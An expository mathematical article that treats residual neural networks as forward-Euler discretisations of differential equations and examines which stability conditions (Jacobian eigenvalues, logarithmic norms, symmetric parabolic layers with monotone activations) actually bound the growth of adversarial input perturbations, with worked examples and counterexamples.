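# Deep networks as discretised differential equations: what stability proofs guarantee about perturbed inputs

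## How can a neural network be read as a differential equation?

A deep neural network turns an input into an output by passing a vector of numbers through a sequence of simple operations called layers. In an image classifier, the first vector holds pixel values and the last holds a score for each possible label. A residual network is a deep network whose layers add a computed change to their input instead of replacing it. Numerical analysts use the same kind of update to step a differential equation forward in time, and since about 2017 mathematicians have used this similarity to apply the theory of stable differential equations to neural networks. One purpose of that theory is to bound how much a small change in the input can grow as it passes through the layers. These bounds matter in practice because an attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image with a change too small for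 a person to notice.

### The residual update as a time step

The numbers that a layer receives or produces are its features, written y. A simple layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix K, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function σ to every entry of the result. Two common activations are tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Both are monotone, meaning they never decrease as their input grows. Training adjusts K and b in each layer so that the network fits a set of labelled examples.

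Adding layers to a plain network of this kind does not always help. As Thorpe and van Gennip (2019), in *Deep Limits of Residual Neural Networks*, recount, deeper networks sometimes had a larger error on the very data that had trained them, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Residual networks addressed the problem with a shortcut that carries the old features past the layer unchanged. The layer then has to learn only the difference between its input and the desired output. Haber and Ruthotto (2019), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, put a positive factor h in front of that difference, so that the update reads

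y_{j+1} = y_j + hF(y_j),

where F stands for whatever the layer computes, for instance σ(Ky + b). Subtracting y_j and dividing by h gives (y_{j+1} − y_j)/h = F(y_j). The left side is an average rate of change over an interval of length h, and as h shrinks the relation becomes the differential equation dy/dt = F(y).

The layer update is one step of the forward Euler scheme, the simplest way to solve such an equation numerically. The scheme computes the direction F(y) at the current point, moves in that direction for a time h, and repeats. Depth therefore corresponds to time, with layer j at t = jh and N layers reaching the final time T = Nh. Because each layer has its own weights, F generally changes with t as well. The original residual networks contain no factor h, and *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations* (Ruthotto and Haber, 2018) treats them as Euler schemes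 with a step of 1. A neural ODE has no fixed layers and uses a numerical solver to solve the equation instead.

Suppose a network has a single feature, with F(y) = −tanh(y), step size h = 0.5 and y₀ = 1. The first layer gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.619, the second 0.619 − 0.5 × 0.551 = 0.344, and the third 0.344 − 0.5 × 0.331 = 0.178. The exact solution of dy/dt = −tanh(y) at T = 1.5 is 0.259, so three layers give an error of 0.081. Six layers with h = 0.25 give 0.222, an error of 0.037. Halving the step roughly halves the error because forward Euler is a first-order method.

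Every layer in this example has the same weights. In trained networks the weights differ between layers, and a small step is then not enough to keep the network close to a differential equation. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) bounds the gap between a network with T = 1 and an equation that interpolates its layers by C(e^L − 1)/(2NL), where L limits how fast F can vary with y and C measures how sharply the solution bends. If neighbouring layers differ a lot, C grows in proportion to N and the bound stops shrinking as layers are added. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the weights alternate between 1 and −1 and each layer computes the square of its weight. Starting from zero, the network outputs 1 at every depth, while the equation obtained by interpolating the weights gives 1/3.

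The empirical evidence that trained networks behave this way is mixed. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) reports measurements in which the average size of the added change falls roughly as one over the number of residual blocks, as a fixed T would require. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained networks of increasing depth and found a different differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither, depending partly on the smoothness of the activation. Sander and colleagues proved that gradient descent keeps neighbouring layers close, but only for linear layers, a small initial loss and weights that start out close together. Thorpe and van Gennip obtain a limit by adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring layers. For an arbitrary trained network, the equation is therefore only a model of the layers,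 and applying a theorem about the equation to the network requires a further argument.

### Convolution filters as differential operators

Networks for images rarely use a full weight matrix. They use convolutions, which slide a short filter of weights along the data and apply it at each position. Ruthotto and Haber showed that such a filter is itself a discretised differential operator, this time in space. Take a one-dimensional signal sampled at points a distance Δx apart, and a filter [θ₁ θ₂ θ₃] that replaces each value by θ₁ times its left neighbour, plus θ₂ times itself, plus θ₃ times its right neighbour. Any such filter splits in exactly one way into three parts:

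[θ₁ θ₂ θ₃] = (β₁/4)[1 2 1] + (β₂/2Δx)[−1 0 1] + (β₃/Δx²)[−1 2 −1].

The first part is a weighted average of neighbouring values, the second is a first difference, and the third is a second difference. Solving for the coefficients gives β₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃, β₂ = Δx(θ₃ − θ₁) and β₃ = Δx²(θ₂ − θ₁ − θ₃)/4.

For the filter [0 3 1], these formulas give β₁ = 4, β₂ = Δx and β₃ = Δx²/2. The three parts are then [1 2 1], [−0.5 0 0.5] and [−0.5 1 −0.5], which add up to [0 3 1]. Applied to the neighbouring values 1, 2 and 4, the filter returns 10. The average contributes 9, the first difference 1.5 and the second difference −0.5.

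As Δx goes to zero with the β's held fixed, the average tends to β₁y, the first difference to β₂ ∂y/∂x and the second difference to −β₃ ∂²y/∂x². Ruthotto and Haber write the last term with a plus sign, but the pattern [−1 2 −1] approximates minus the second derivative, so β₃ must change sign in their version. In physics, these terms describe reaction (a quantity grows or decays where it is), convection (it travels) and diffusion (it spreads out). In the equation dy/dt = Ky, a negative β₃ smooths a bump and a positive one sharpens it. In a real layer, the activation and a second set of weights also act on the result, so the sign of β₃ alone does not determine what the layer does.

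The coefficients depend on the resolution. If the same three weights act on a grid twice as fine, the convection coefficient halves and the diffusion coefficient falls to a quarter. Ruthotto and Haber suggest using this dependence to train on coarse images first and then convert the weights for finer ones. A 3 × 3 filter on a two-dimensional image splits in the same way into nine operators, and several image channels give a system of coupled partial differential equations. A designer can also start from an equation with known behaviour and derive a layer from it. For example, Ruthotto and Haber's symmetric layer −Kᵀσ(Ky + b) becomes the heat equation when K is the gradient, b is zero and σ is the identity.

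### Perturbations, norms and the Lipschitz constant

An adversarial perturbation is a change of bounded size chosen to make a classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range, and they succeeded for every image they tried on every network. One network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.54%, but changes of typically 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as large made the digits hard to read, yet about half were still classified correctly, so average accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to the worst case.

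The size of a perturbation r has two standard definitions. The ℓ2 norm ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm ‖r‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A bound in one norm can therefore be weak when converted to the other. Below, ‖·‖ without a subscript is the ℓ2 norm.

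The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance that the function allows. When functions are applied in sequence, the product of their constants bounds the constant of the whole, so Szegedy and colleagues could bound a network by bounding each layer. For the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they found bounds between 2.75 and 11. The product, about 793,000, is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. A small enough bound would rule out damaging perturbations, but they warn that a large one does not prove that such perturbations exist.

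### The stability inequality

For the differential equation the corresponding question concerns two solutions that start from slightly different initial features y(0) and ỹ(0). Ruthotto and Haber call the forward propagation stable if there is a constant M > 0, independent of T, such that

‖y(T) − ỹ(T)‖ ≤ M‖y(0) − ỹ(0)‖.

The initial features are the input to the first residual layer. Earlier operations, such as widening the image into more channels, can also enlarge a perturbation, and M does not include this effect.

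M must be independent of T, because if it could grow with T, every equation with a Lipschitz right-hand side would satisfy the inequality and count as stable. Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the features. Then the distance between two solutions grows at a rate of at most L times its current value, so by Grönwall's inequality it is at most e^{LT}‖y(0) − ỹ(0)‖ at time T. The same bound follows directly from the layers. Each layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + hL, so N layers stretch them by at most (1 + hL)^N, which never exceeds e^{LT}. For dy/dt = y, the distance grows by a factor of exactly e^T, so a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.027 at T = 1 and about 220 at T = 10.

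For a single finished network, T is fixed, so e^{LT} is just a number, which can be useful when LT is small. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, use a similar bound, e^{δT}, in which a sharper constant δ replaces L and may be zero or negative. They aim for a moderate positive δ because they expect a stricter requirement to reduce accuracy. But the bound gets large quickly. In an example from *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025), δ is about 4.65 and T is 1, so the bound allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of about 105, which is then multiplied by the norm of a further weight matrix. The definition with M puts no limit on M, so a network with M = 1,000 counts as stable even though small perturbations may still easily cause it to make errors. When M = 1, the network is non-expansive, meaning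 that no two points move apart.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Papers on neural networks use "stability" to mean at least three properties, and proving one does not prove the others.

| Property | What it compares | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | a solution and an equilibrium (a point where F = 0) | solutions that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close to it |
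| Uniform bound | any two solutions | their distance never exceeds M times its initial value |
| Contraction | any two solutions | their distance shrinks at least as fast as e^{−ρt}, for some ρ > 0 |

Contraction implies the uniform bound with M = 1, but the converse is false. A rotation of the plane preserves all distances, so it satisfies the bound without contracting anything.

Lyapunov stability differs from the other notions because it concerns the neighbourhood of particular points. For example, the equation dy/dt = y − y³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, and every solution that starts near one of them converges to it. But solutions that start at 0.01 and −0.01 converge to opposite equilibria, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to nearly 2. Starting points ten times closer together on either side of 0 end up just as far apart, so no single M bounds the ratio of final to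 initial distance for all pairs and all T. This behaviour may well be useful somewhere in a classifier, which has to separate similar images with different labels, but the stability of the equilibria does not protect an input near the dividing point against small perturbations.

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, raise a related objection to asymptotic stability, the property that perturbed solutions eventually converge. A network stops at a finite T, and the distance between solutions can become arbitrarily large before then. Their definition of contraction, in the table, excludes this. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) gives a common looser definition under the name incremental exponential stability. It allows a constant in front of the exponential, so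 the distance can grow somewhat at first.

### Why Haber and Ruthotto asked for stability

Haber and Ruthotto brought these ideas to deep learning because they wanted networks that were less sensitive to input changes and could be trained at any depth. An unstable propagation can amplify noise or a deliberate perturbation until the network assigns the wrong label. It can also make gradients explode, because training propagates derivatives backwards through the same layers, and the transposes of the factors that stretch a perturbation also stretch the derivatives. Strongly contracting layers wipe out differences between inputs and leave gradients too small to learn from. Haber and Ruthotto therefore looked for equations that neither amplify nor damp the features much, and required h to be small enough for the discrete network to inherit this behaviour.

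Their third reason was generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. They argued that new examples resemble perturbed versions of the training examples, so a network that amplifies perturbations will generalise poorly. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because a network can be accurate on new data and still be extremely sensitive to perturbations in particular directions. The digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues mislabelled fewer than 2% of new images but failed completely under tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input.

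## Do the eigenvalues of the Jacobian show whether a network is stable?

Checking the stability inequality directly would require solving the differential equation from every pair of starting points, so Haber and Ruthotto proposed a test on the weights. A small gap z between two solutions approximately satisfies dz/dt = Jz, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the features. J multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number λ, called the eigenvalue. If J stays constant, a gap along an eigenvector changes by a factor of e^{λt} over time t. The real part of λ gives the rate of growth or decay, and a nonzero imaginary part gives a rotation.

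Their 2017 condition requires that no eigenvalue of J has a positive real part at any time and that the weights change slowly with depth. They write features as rows, so their layer in column form is σ(Kᵀy + b), and the chain rule gives J = DKᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slope at each entry. A monotone activation has no negative slopes, and from this they concluded that it is enough to check the eigenvalues of K, which are also those of Kᵀ. The discrete network must also satisfy |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of J, which limits the time step h.

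The condition on J is not sufficient for stability, because a small gap can still grow without limit in a network that meets it. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) called it sufficient in *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* and relied on it for several designs, including Hamiltonian networks.

### Three networks with two features

Haber and Ruthotto illustrate the condition with three small networks. Each has ten identical layers, h = 0.1, tanh activations and no bias, so T = 1. Below, [[a, b], [c, d]] stands for the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). The last column gives the distance between two points that start at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), which are 0.283 apart. The original example plots the points' paths, and the distances here come from running the layer formula.

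| Weights | Eigenvalues | Distance after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| K₊ = [[2, −2], [0, 2]] | 2 and 2 | 1.207 |
| K₋ = [[−2, 0], [2, −2]] | −2 and −2 | 0.079 |
| K₀ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] | i and −i | 0.297 |

With K₊, the two points move in opposite directions and end up more than four times as far apart. With K₀, they circle the origin and the distance between them grows by only about 5%. This growth comes from the forward Euler scheme, which multiplies the distance by |1 + 0.1i|, or about 1.005, at each of the ten steps.

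K₋ meets the condition, but Haber and Ruthotto count it as a failure because it pulls every input towards the origin. If the two points have different labels, the classifier at the end of the network has to distinguish points only 0.079 apart, and after 100 such layers they would be about 10⁻⁹ apart. Recovering the input from the output is then extremely sensitive to error, which Haber and Ruthotto compare to solving the heat equation backwards in time. They add that moderate contraction may still help with noisy inputs because it damps rapid oscillations.

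To keep both growth and loss small, they recommend weight matrices whose eigenvalues have real parts close to zero. Antisymmetric matrices (Kᵀ = −K) have purely imaginary eigenvalues, and K₀ is the simplest example. One of their proposed networks replaces K with (K − Kᵀ)/2 and subtracts a small multiple of the identity to offset the growth from forward Euler.

### Growth before decay

Negative eigenvalues guarantee that a gap eventually shrinks if J is constant, but it can grow first. Take J = A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]], whose eigenvalues are both −1. The solution of dz/dt = Az is z(t) = e^{At}z(0), with

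e^{At} = e^{−t}[[1, 10t], [0, 1]].

A gap of (0, 1) becomes (3.68, 0.37) at t = 1, when the largest stretch over all directions is about 3.7. This stretch peaks near t = 1, which is when a network with T = 1 stops. It takes until t ≈ 3.6 for every gap to become smaller than it was at the start.

Since 3.7 is also close to the maximum over all times, this equation still satisfies the stability inequality, with M ≈ 3.72. The eigenvalues do not determine M. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 leaves them at −1 but raises the stretch at t = 1 to about 368.

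The condition allows real parts of exactly zero, in which case there may be no M. For example, let Kᵀ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], whose eigenvalues are both zero, and use tanh without a bias. The second feature then stays constant, and the first changes at a rate of tanh(y₂). A solution that starts at (0, 0) stays there, while one that starts at (0, 0.1) drifts away. The gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 10 at T = 100, and continues to grow in proportion to T. Haber and Ruthotto recommend real parts near zero, which does not exclude this matrix.

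### Weights that change with depth

Because each layer has its own weights, J changes with time. It is tempting to freeze J at each moment and check the eigenvalues of each frozen matrix. The standard counterexample is due to Markus and Yamabe. It starts from B = [[0.5, 1], [−1, −1]] and turns this matrix clockwise at one radian per unit of time. Turning a matrix does not change its eigenvalues, so at every moment they are (−1 ± i√7)/4, with real part −1/4. Yet one solution, which *An efficient implementation of the Hill-Harmonic Balance method* writes out, is

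z(t) = e^{t/2}(−cos t, sin t).

One solution grows in length by a factor of about 148 by t = 10. *An efficient implementation of the Hill-Harmonic Balance method to obtain Floquet exponents* (2017) also shows a second solution, which decays as e^{−t}. Whether the gap grows or shrinks therefore depends on its initial direction.

Josić and Rosenbaum explain the growth geometrically in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. B pushes some vectors away from the origin. For example, it maps (1, 0) to (0.5, −1), which has a positive component along (1, 0). If B were constant, a solution in the region where this happens would grow briefly, then leave the region and decay. Because the matrix rotates, the region moves with the solution, which keeps growing. A rotating matrix can therefore produce lasting growth only if the matrix held fixed would already let some vectors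 lengthen temporarily.

Their theorem also gives the range of speeds at which solutions grow, which for B is about 0.29 to 1.71 radians per unit of time clockwise. Solutions decay at slower speeds, as Haber and Ruthotto's requirement would suggest, and also at faster ones. For B, "slowly" therefore means below about 0.29 radians per unit of time, but this threshold differs between matrices, and the eigenvalues alone do not determine it.

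*The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024) includes a lemma showing that a linear system is stable if its coefficients vary slowly enough and the eigenvalues of its frozen matrices all have uniformly negative real parts. A network designed to have real parts close to zero has little or no margin below zero. Haber and Ruthotto penalise differences between the weights of neighbouring layers during training, which encourages slow change but does not ensure that it is slow enough. They also point to a more accurate criterion based on "kinematic eigenvalues", which take the time dependence into account.

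In a nonlinear network, J = DKᵀ changes even if K is constant, because the slopes in D depend on the features, which also change. For this reason, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Contractivity of neural ODEs* that stable eigenvalues for every possible D do not guarantee stability. They call the eigenvalue condition necessary but not sufficient, although in general it is not necessary either for matrices that vary with time. Josić and Rosenbaum describe a rotating matrix, due to Wu, whose eigenvalues are always −13 and 2, but for which all solutions decay despite the positive eigenvalue.

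### From the eigenvalues of K to those of J

Haber and Ruthotto's last step was to replace the eigenvalues of J by those of K. Multiplying by non-negative slopes seems harmless, and for a single feature it is. With two features it can turn a stable matrix into an unstable one, as an example worked out here shows. Let Kᵀ = [[1, −4], [1, −2]]. Its eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.32i, so K passes the test. With slopes D = diag(1, 0.1), the Jacobian is

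DKᵀ = [[1, −4], [0.1, −0.2]],

and its eigenvalues are 0.4 ± 0.2i. On its own, the first feature grows, and K is stable only because the second feature holds it back. The small slope weakens the second feature and leaves the first at full strength.

A tanh layer can have these slopes, because the slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 and 0.1 at an input of about 1.82. If the bias changes with time to keep the two inputs at 0 and 1.82 along one solution, J stays equal to this matrix along that solution. A tiny gap between that solution and a nearby one then grows in proportion to e^{0.4t}, although K never changes.

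With two features, if K satisfies the eigenvalue condition, then DKᵀ satisfies it for every choice of non-negative slopes exactly when neither diagonal entry of K is positive. The slopes multiply the determinant by a non-negative number, so they can break the condition only by making the sum of the diagonal entries positive.

With any number of features, the step from K to J is valid if the symmetric matrix K + Kᵀ has no positive eigenvalue. If all slopes are positive, DKᵀ has the same eigenvalues as D^{1/2}KᵀD^{1/2}, whose symmetric part is half of D^{1/2}(K + Kᵀ)D^{1/2}. The real part of a matrix's eigenvalue never exceeds the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part, which here is at most zero. The case where some slopes are zero follows by taking a limit. Antisymmetric matrices meet the condition because K + Kᵀ = 0, and so do matrices of the form −CᵀC. The condition is sufficient but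 not necessary, since it is also enough that PKᵀ + KP has no positive eigenvalue for some diagonal matrix P with positive entries.

Chang and colleagues are therefore right that antisymmetric weights give J only imaginary eigenvalues, whatever the slopes. This does not solve the problems of temporary growth and of a J that varies with time.

### The logarithmic norm

A more reliable test is to track the distance between two solutions. This uses the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian J, written μ(J), which is the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2. For A above, S = [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], so μ(A) = 4 even though both eigenvalues of A are −1.

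Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the symmetric part to bound the distance. Let z = y − ỹ now be the gap between any two solutions, not necessarily a small one. Its squared length changes at the rate

d‖z‖²/dt = 2z·(F(y) − F(ỹ)).

The difference F(y) − F(ỹ) equals the average of J over the straight line from ỹ to y, multiplied by z. The antisymmetric part of J contributes nothing, since z·Nz = 0 for every antisymmetric N. What remains is an average of z·Sz, and each such term is at most μ(J)‖z‖². If μ(J) ≤ m(t) for all features at time t, then d‖z‖²/dt ≤ 2m(t)‖z‖², and Grönwall's inequality gives

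‖z(T)‖ ≤ exp(∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt) ‖z(0)‖.

If m(t) is never positive, the equation is non-expansive and M = 1. If m(t) ≤ −ρ for some ρ > 0, it is contractive. The weights may change at any speed, because the argument applies separately at each moment. Meunier and colleagues write that the earlier eigenvalue condition "only relies on intuition" and object that the phrase "vary slowly" is too vague to apply. Their proposition replaces both the eigenvalue test and the requirement of slow variation.

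The proposition also gives a lower bound, which uses the smallest eigenvalue of S instead of the largest and limits how much information the equation can lose. For the Markus–Yamabe matrix, S has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1 at every moment. One solution grows as e^{t/2} and the other decays as e^{−t}, so both bounds are exact. In other cases the upper bound is very loose, because it is calculated as if the gap always pointed in the direction of fastest growth. For A, it allows a stretch of e⁴ ≈ 55 at t = 1, while the actual maximum is 3.7. A positive logarithmic norm therefore does not prove instability.

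### Why antisymmetric weights are not enough

K₀ shows how much the activation matters. When both slopes are 1, J is antisymmetric, its logarithmic norm is zero, and all distances stay constant. With D = diag(1, 0.1), the Jacobian and its symmetric part become

DK₀ᵀ = [[0, 1], [−0.1, 0]] and S = [[0, 0.45], [0.45, 0]].

The eigenvalues of J are still imaginary, about ±0.32i, but its logarithmic norm is 0.45. A gap in the direction (1, 1) initially grows at that rate. A formula by Guglielmi and colleagues for two-feature matrices gives the same value. Haber and Ruthotto's claim that the antisymmetric network is stable is based on the eigenvalues of J, so it does not rule out this growth.

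If the slopes stay at these values, the gap moves around an ellipse and never exceeds √10 ≈ 3.2 times its initial length. A second calculation worked out here shows that changing slopes can make it grow more. With slopes (1, 0.1), a gap that starts at (0, 1) becomes (3.16, 0) after about 4.97 units of time. If the two slopes are then exchanged, the gap becomes (0, −10) after another 4.97 units. Each repeat of this cycle multiplies the gap's length by ten. No M independent of T exists, even though K₀ never changes and every frozen Jacobian has imaginary eigenvalues. Suitable biases produce these slopes along one solution of a tanh network, although the biases have to jump at each exchange. Haber and Ruthotto's training penalty also discourages jumps in the bias, so a trained network need not behave this way, but their eigenvalue condition does not prevent it.

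Subtracting a multiple of the identity helps only if the multiple is large enough. With slopes of 1 and 0.1, K₀ᵀ − gI has a non-positive logarithmic norm after multiplication by D only when g is at least 1.42, which is more than the strength of the rotation. Such strong damping brings back the loss of information seen with K₋.

### Controlling the logarithmic norm in training

Guglielmi and colleagues compute the largest logarithmic norm over all permitted activation slopes, then find the smallest lower bound on the slopes that keeps this maximum from being positive. For the matrix [[−2, 1], [2, −3]], the logarithmic norm is about −0.92 when all slopes are 1, but the guarantee requires every slope to be at least 0.202. The slope of tanh falls below this value once the absolute value of its input exceeds about 1.44. They therefore use an activation whose slope never drops below 0.1 and subtract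 a multiple of the identity from the weight matrix whenever it violates the condition during training.

On handwritten digits, this reduced accuracy on clean images only from 97.1% to 96.8%. Under an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.06 in a single gradient step, accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 34.3% for the same network with ordinary training. The gain is useful, but accuracy under a single-step attack is weak evidence of robustness, and the proof covers only the differential equation in the middle of the network. De Marinis and colleagues refine the method by seeking the smallest overall change to the weight matrix that brings the worst logarithmic norm down to a chosen value.

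The result also depends on how one measures distance. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) develops logarithmic norms for other distances, including ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ logarithmic norm of J is its largest row sum, where each sum adds the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries in the row. The slopes multiply each row by a non-negative number, so if every sum for Kᵀ is at most zero, every sum remains at most zero for any D. The rows of K₋ᵀ are (−2, 2) and (0, −2), with sums 0 and −2, so the ℓ∞ distance between two solutions never increases. The Euclidean logarithmic norm does not show this, because it is positive for some D, such as about 0.25 for D = diag(1, 0.1).

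In the Euclidean norm, the ℓ∞ result gives M = √n for n features, which is 1.4 for this network but 28 for one with 784 features. The result also requires each diagonal entry to be negative and large enough in magnitude to outweigh the rest of its row, so it does not apply to K₀, whose diagonal entries are zero.

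## Why do monotone activations protect against perturbed features?

The logarithmic norm of the Jacobian shows whether the distance between two solutions can grow, but for a general weight matrix one has to check it for every combination of activation slopes. Ruthotto and Haber avoided this check by using a symmetric layer, −Kᵀσ(Ky + b), which has a non-positive logarithmic norm for any weights, provided that σ never decreases.

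### Layers with two weight matrices

Many residual networks use two weight matrices in each layer. The first, K₁, maps the features to intermediate values called hidden units. The activation σ acts on each unit, and the second matrix, K₂, maps the results back to features. The layer computes K₂σ(K₁y + b), and its Jacobian is J = K₂DK₁, where D again holds the activation slopes. Ruthotto and Haber point out that the eigenvalues of this product are unknown for arbitrary K₁ and K₂, which makes stability hard to prove.

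Zhang and Schaeffer (2018) proved in *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants* that the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most exp(∫‖K₁‖‖K₂‖dt), a bound based on the size of the weights. Here ‖K‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which K can stretch a vector. Like e^{LT}, this bound can grow exponentially with T. It also stays the same when K₂ is replaced by −K₂, even if one choice pulls solutions together and the other pushes them apart.

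Now let K₂ = −K₁ᵀ and write K for K₁. The Jacobian becomes J = −KᵀDK, and for any direction v,

v·Jv = −(Kv)·D(Kv) = −Σᵢ dᵢ(Kv)ᵢ².

Each term is a square multiplied by a non-negative slope dᵢ, so the sum cannot be negative and v·Jv cannot be positive. J is also symmetric, so its logarithmic norm is its largest eigenvalue, which is at most zero. In a layer with one weight matrix, unequal slopes can cause growth because D multiplies the weights from one side only. Here K and Kᵀ are on either side of D, so the slopes only scale each square.

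A short calculation, worked out here, shows that K₂ can vary very little. Take a single hidden unit with nonzero input weights v, output weights u and slope d > 0. Its Jacobian is d·uvᵀ, with logarithmic norm d(u·v + ‖u‖‖v‖)/2. This is never negative, and it is zero only if u = −cv for some c ≥ 0. With several units, a guarantee for all slopes must hold when every slope but one is zero, so the same condition applies to each unit. K₂ must therefore be −K₁ᵀ with each column scaled by a non-negative factor.

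### The parabolic network

Ruthotto and Haber call the network defined by

dy/dt = −K(t)ᵀσ(K(t)y + b(t))

a parabolic network, because the heat equation belongs to the class of parabolic partial differential equations. To see the connection, let y hold the temperatures of a row of cells, let K compute the differences yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ between neighbours, and let σ be the identity with no bias. Away from the ends of the row, the equation then reads

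dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ₋₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁.

A cell at temperature 1 among cells at 0 cools at a rate of 2, while its two neighbours each warm at a rate of 1. Heat flow gradually evens out such differences, so two rows of cells that start at slightly different temperatures become more alike. Ruthotto and Haber wanted features to behave the same way.

A nonlinear σ gives a nonlinear diffusion equation. *Connections between Numerical Algorithms for PDEs and Neural Networks* (Alt, Schrader and colleagues, 2021) interprets the activation as a flux, meaning the amount that flows between neighbours for a given difference. With tanh, for example, the flux levels off at 1 as the difference grows. In a trained network, K need not compute differences or be square. Because the layer uses K twice, it has half as many weights as a layer with two separate matrices.

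This restriction lowered accuracy only slightly in Ruthotto and Haber's experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a parabolic network with about 500,000 weights reached 88.5%, compared with 89.2% and 89.3% for their two other designs. These figures are for unperturbed test images, so they are not evidence of robustness.

### Proof that the distance does not grow

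Ruthotto and Haber prove that a parabolic network with a monotone activation satisfies the stability inequality (Theorem 1). The proof uses the theory of monotone operators and assumes that the layer contains no normalisation step.

Let y and ỹ be two solutions with the same weights and biases, and let z = y − ỹ. The inputs to the activation are u = Ky + b and ũ = Kỹ + b. The bias cancels in their difference, so u − ũ = Kz.

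First, differentiate the squared distance and insert the equation for each solution:

d‖z‖²/dt = 2z·(dy/dt − dỹ/dt) = −2z·Kᵀ(σ(u) − σ(ũ)).

Next, move K across the inner product. For any vectors z and w, z·Kᵀw = (Kz)·w, which gives

d‖z‖²/dt = −2(Kz)·(σ(u) − σ(ũ)) = −2(u − ũ)·(σ(u) − σ(ũ)).

Then write out the inner product coordinate by coordinate:

d‖z‖²/dt = −2 Σᵢ (uᵢ − ũᵢ)(σ(uᵢ) − σ(ũᵢ)).

If uᵢ is larger than ũᵢ, then σ(uᵢ) is at least as large as σ(ũᵢ), and both factors are non-negative. If uᵢ is smaller, neither factor is positive. Every product is therefore at least zero, and d‖z‖²/dt ≤ 0. Finally, integrating from 0 to T gives

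‖y(T) − ỹ(T)‖ ≤ ‖y(0) − ỹ(0)‖,

which is the stability inequality with M = 1.

The published proof has a strict inequality, d‖z‖²/dt < 0, which would mean that the distance always shrinks. The argument shows only that the distance does not increase. For instance, if Kz = 0, every product is zero and the distance stays the same. This does not affect the theorem, because the last step needs only d‖z‖²/dt ≤ 0.

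### What the proof requires

The weights do not have to be small, because multiplying K by 100 changes the size of the products but not their signs. As with the logarithmic norm, the weights may also change at any speed, or even jump from one value to another. Theorem 1 does not require K to change slowly, although Ruthotto and Haber write later in the same paper that K "should not change drastically in time" if the propagation is to be stable. Zhang and Schaeffer prove the same bound for ReLU with weights that vary in time.

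The proof never uses the activation's derivative, so it covers activations that are not smooth, such as ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Zhang and Schaeffer's version includes a second ReLU, which the original residual networks apply after adding the change to the features. The bound still holds because ReLU never moves two points further apart.

Monotonicity alone is not enough. The proof also requires the minus sign and the same K on both sides of the activation at each moment. Under dy/dt = +σ(y), for example, the squared distance between two solutions y and ỹ changes at a rate of 2(y − ỹ)(σ(y) − σ(ỹ)), which is never negative for a monotone activation, so the distance cannot shrink. With ReLU and positive starting points, the equation becomes dy/dt = y, whose solutions move apart as eᵗ. Monotonicity fixes only the sign of the product, and the rest of the layer determines whether the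 distance between solutions grows or shrinks.

The guarantee also applies only to Euclidean distance. For example, if K = [1, 2], the activation is the identity, and two solutions start with a gap of (1, −1), the gap tends to (1.2, −0.6). Its Euclidean length falls from 1.41 to 1.34, but its largest entry rises from 1 to 1.2. *Translating Diffusion, Wavelets, and Regularisation into Residual Networks* (2020) also notes that a network can be stable in the ℓ2 norm and still overshoot in the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem is about the differential equation, and its bound carries over to a discrete network only if the time step is small enough.

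### Activations that are not monotone

Alt and colleagues state that their own stability result for symmetric layers does not need a monotone activation, and present this as an advance on Ruthotto and Haber. Their result, however, bounds a different quantity, the norm of a single signal. In continuous time and without a bias,

d‖y‖²/dt = −2(Ky)·σ(Ky),

which cannot be positive if σ(s) always has the same sign as s or is zero. This condition is weaker than monotonicity, but it only compares a solution with the zero solution. Alt and colleagues also prove that the output depends continuously on the input, which does not limit how much a perturbation can grow.

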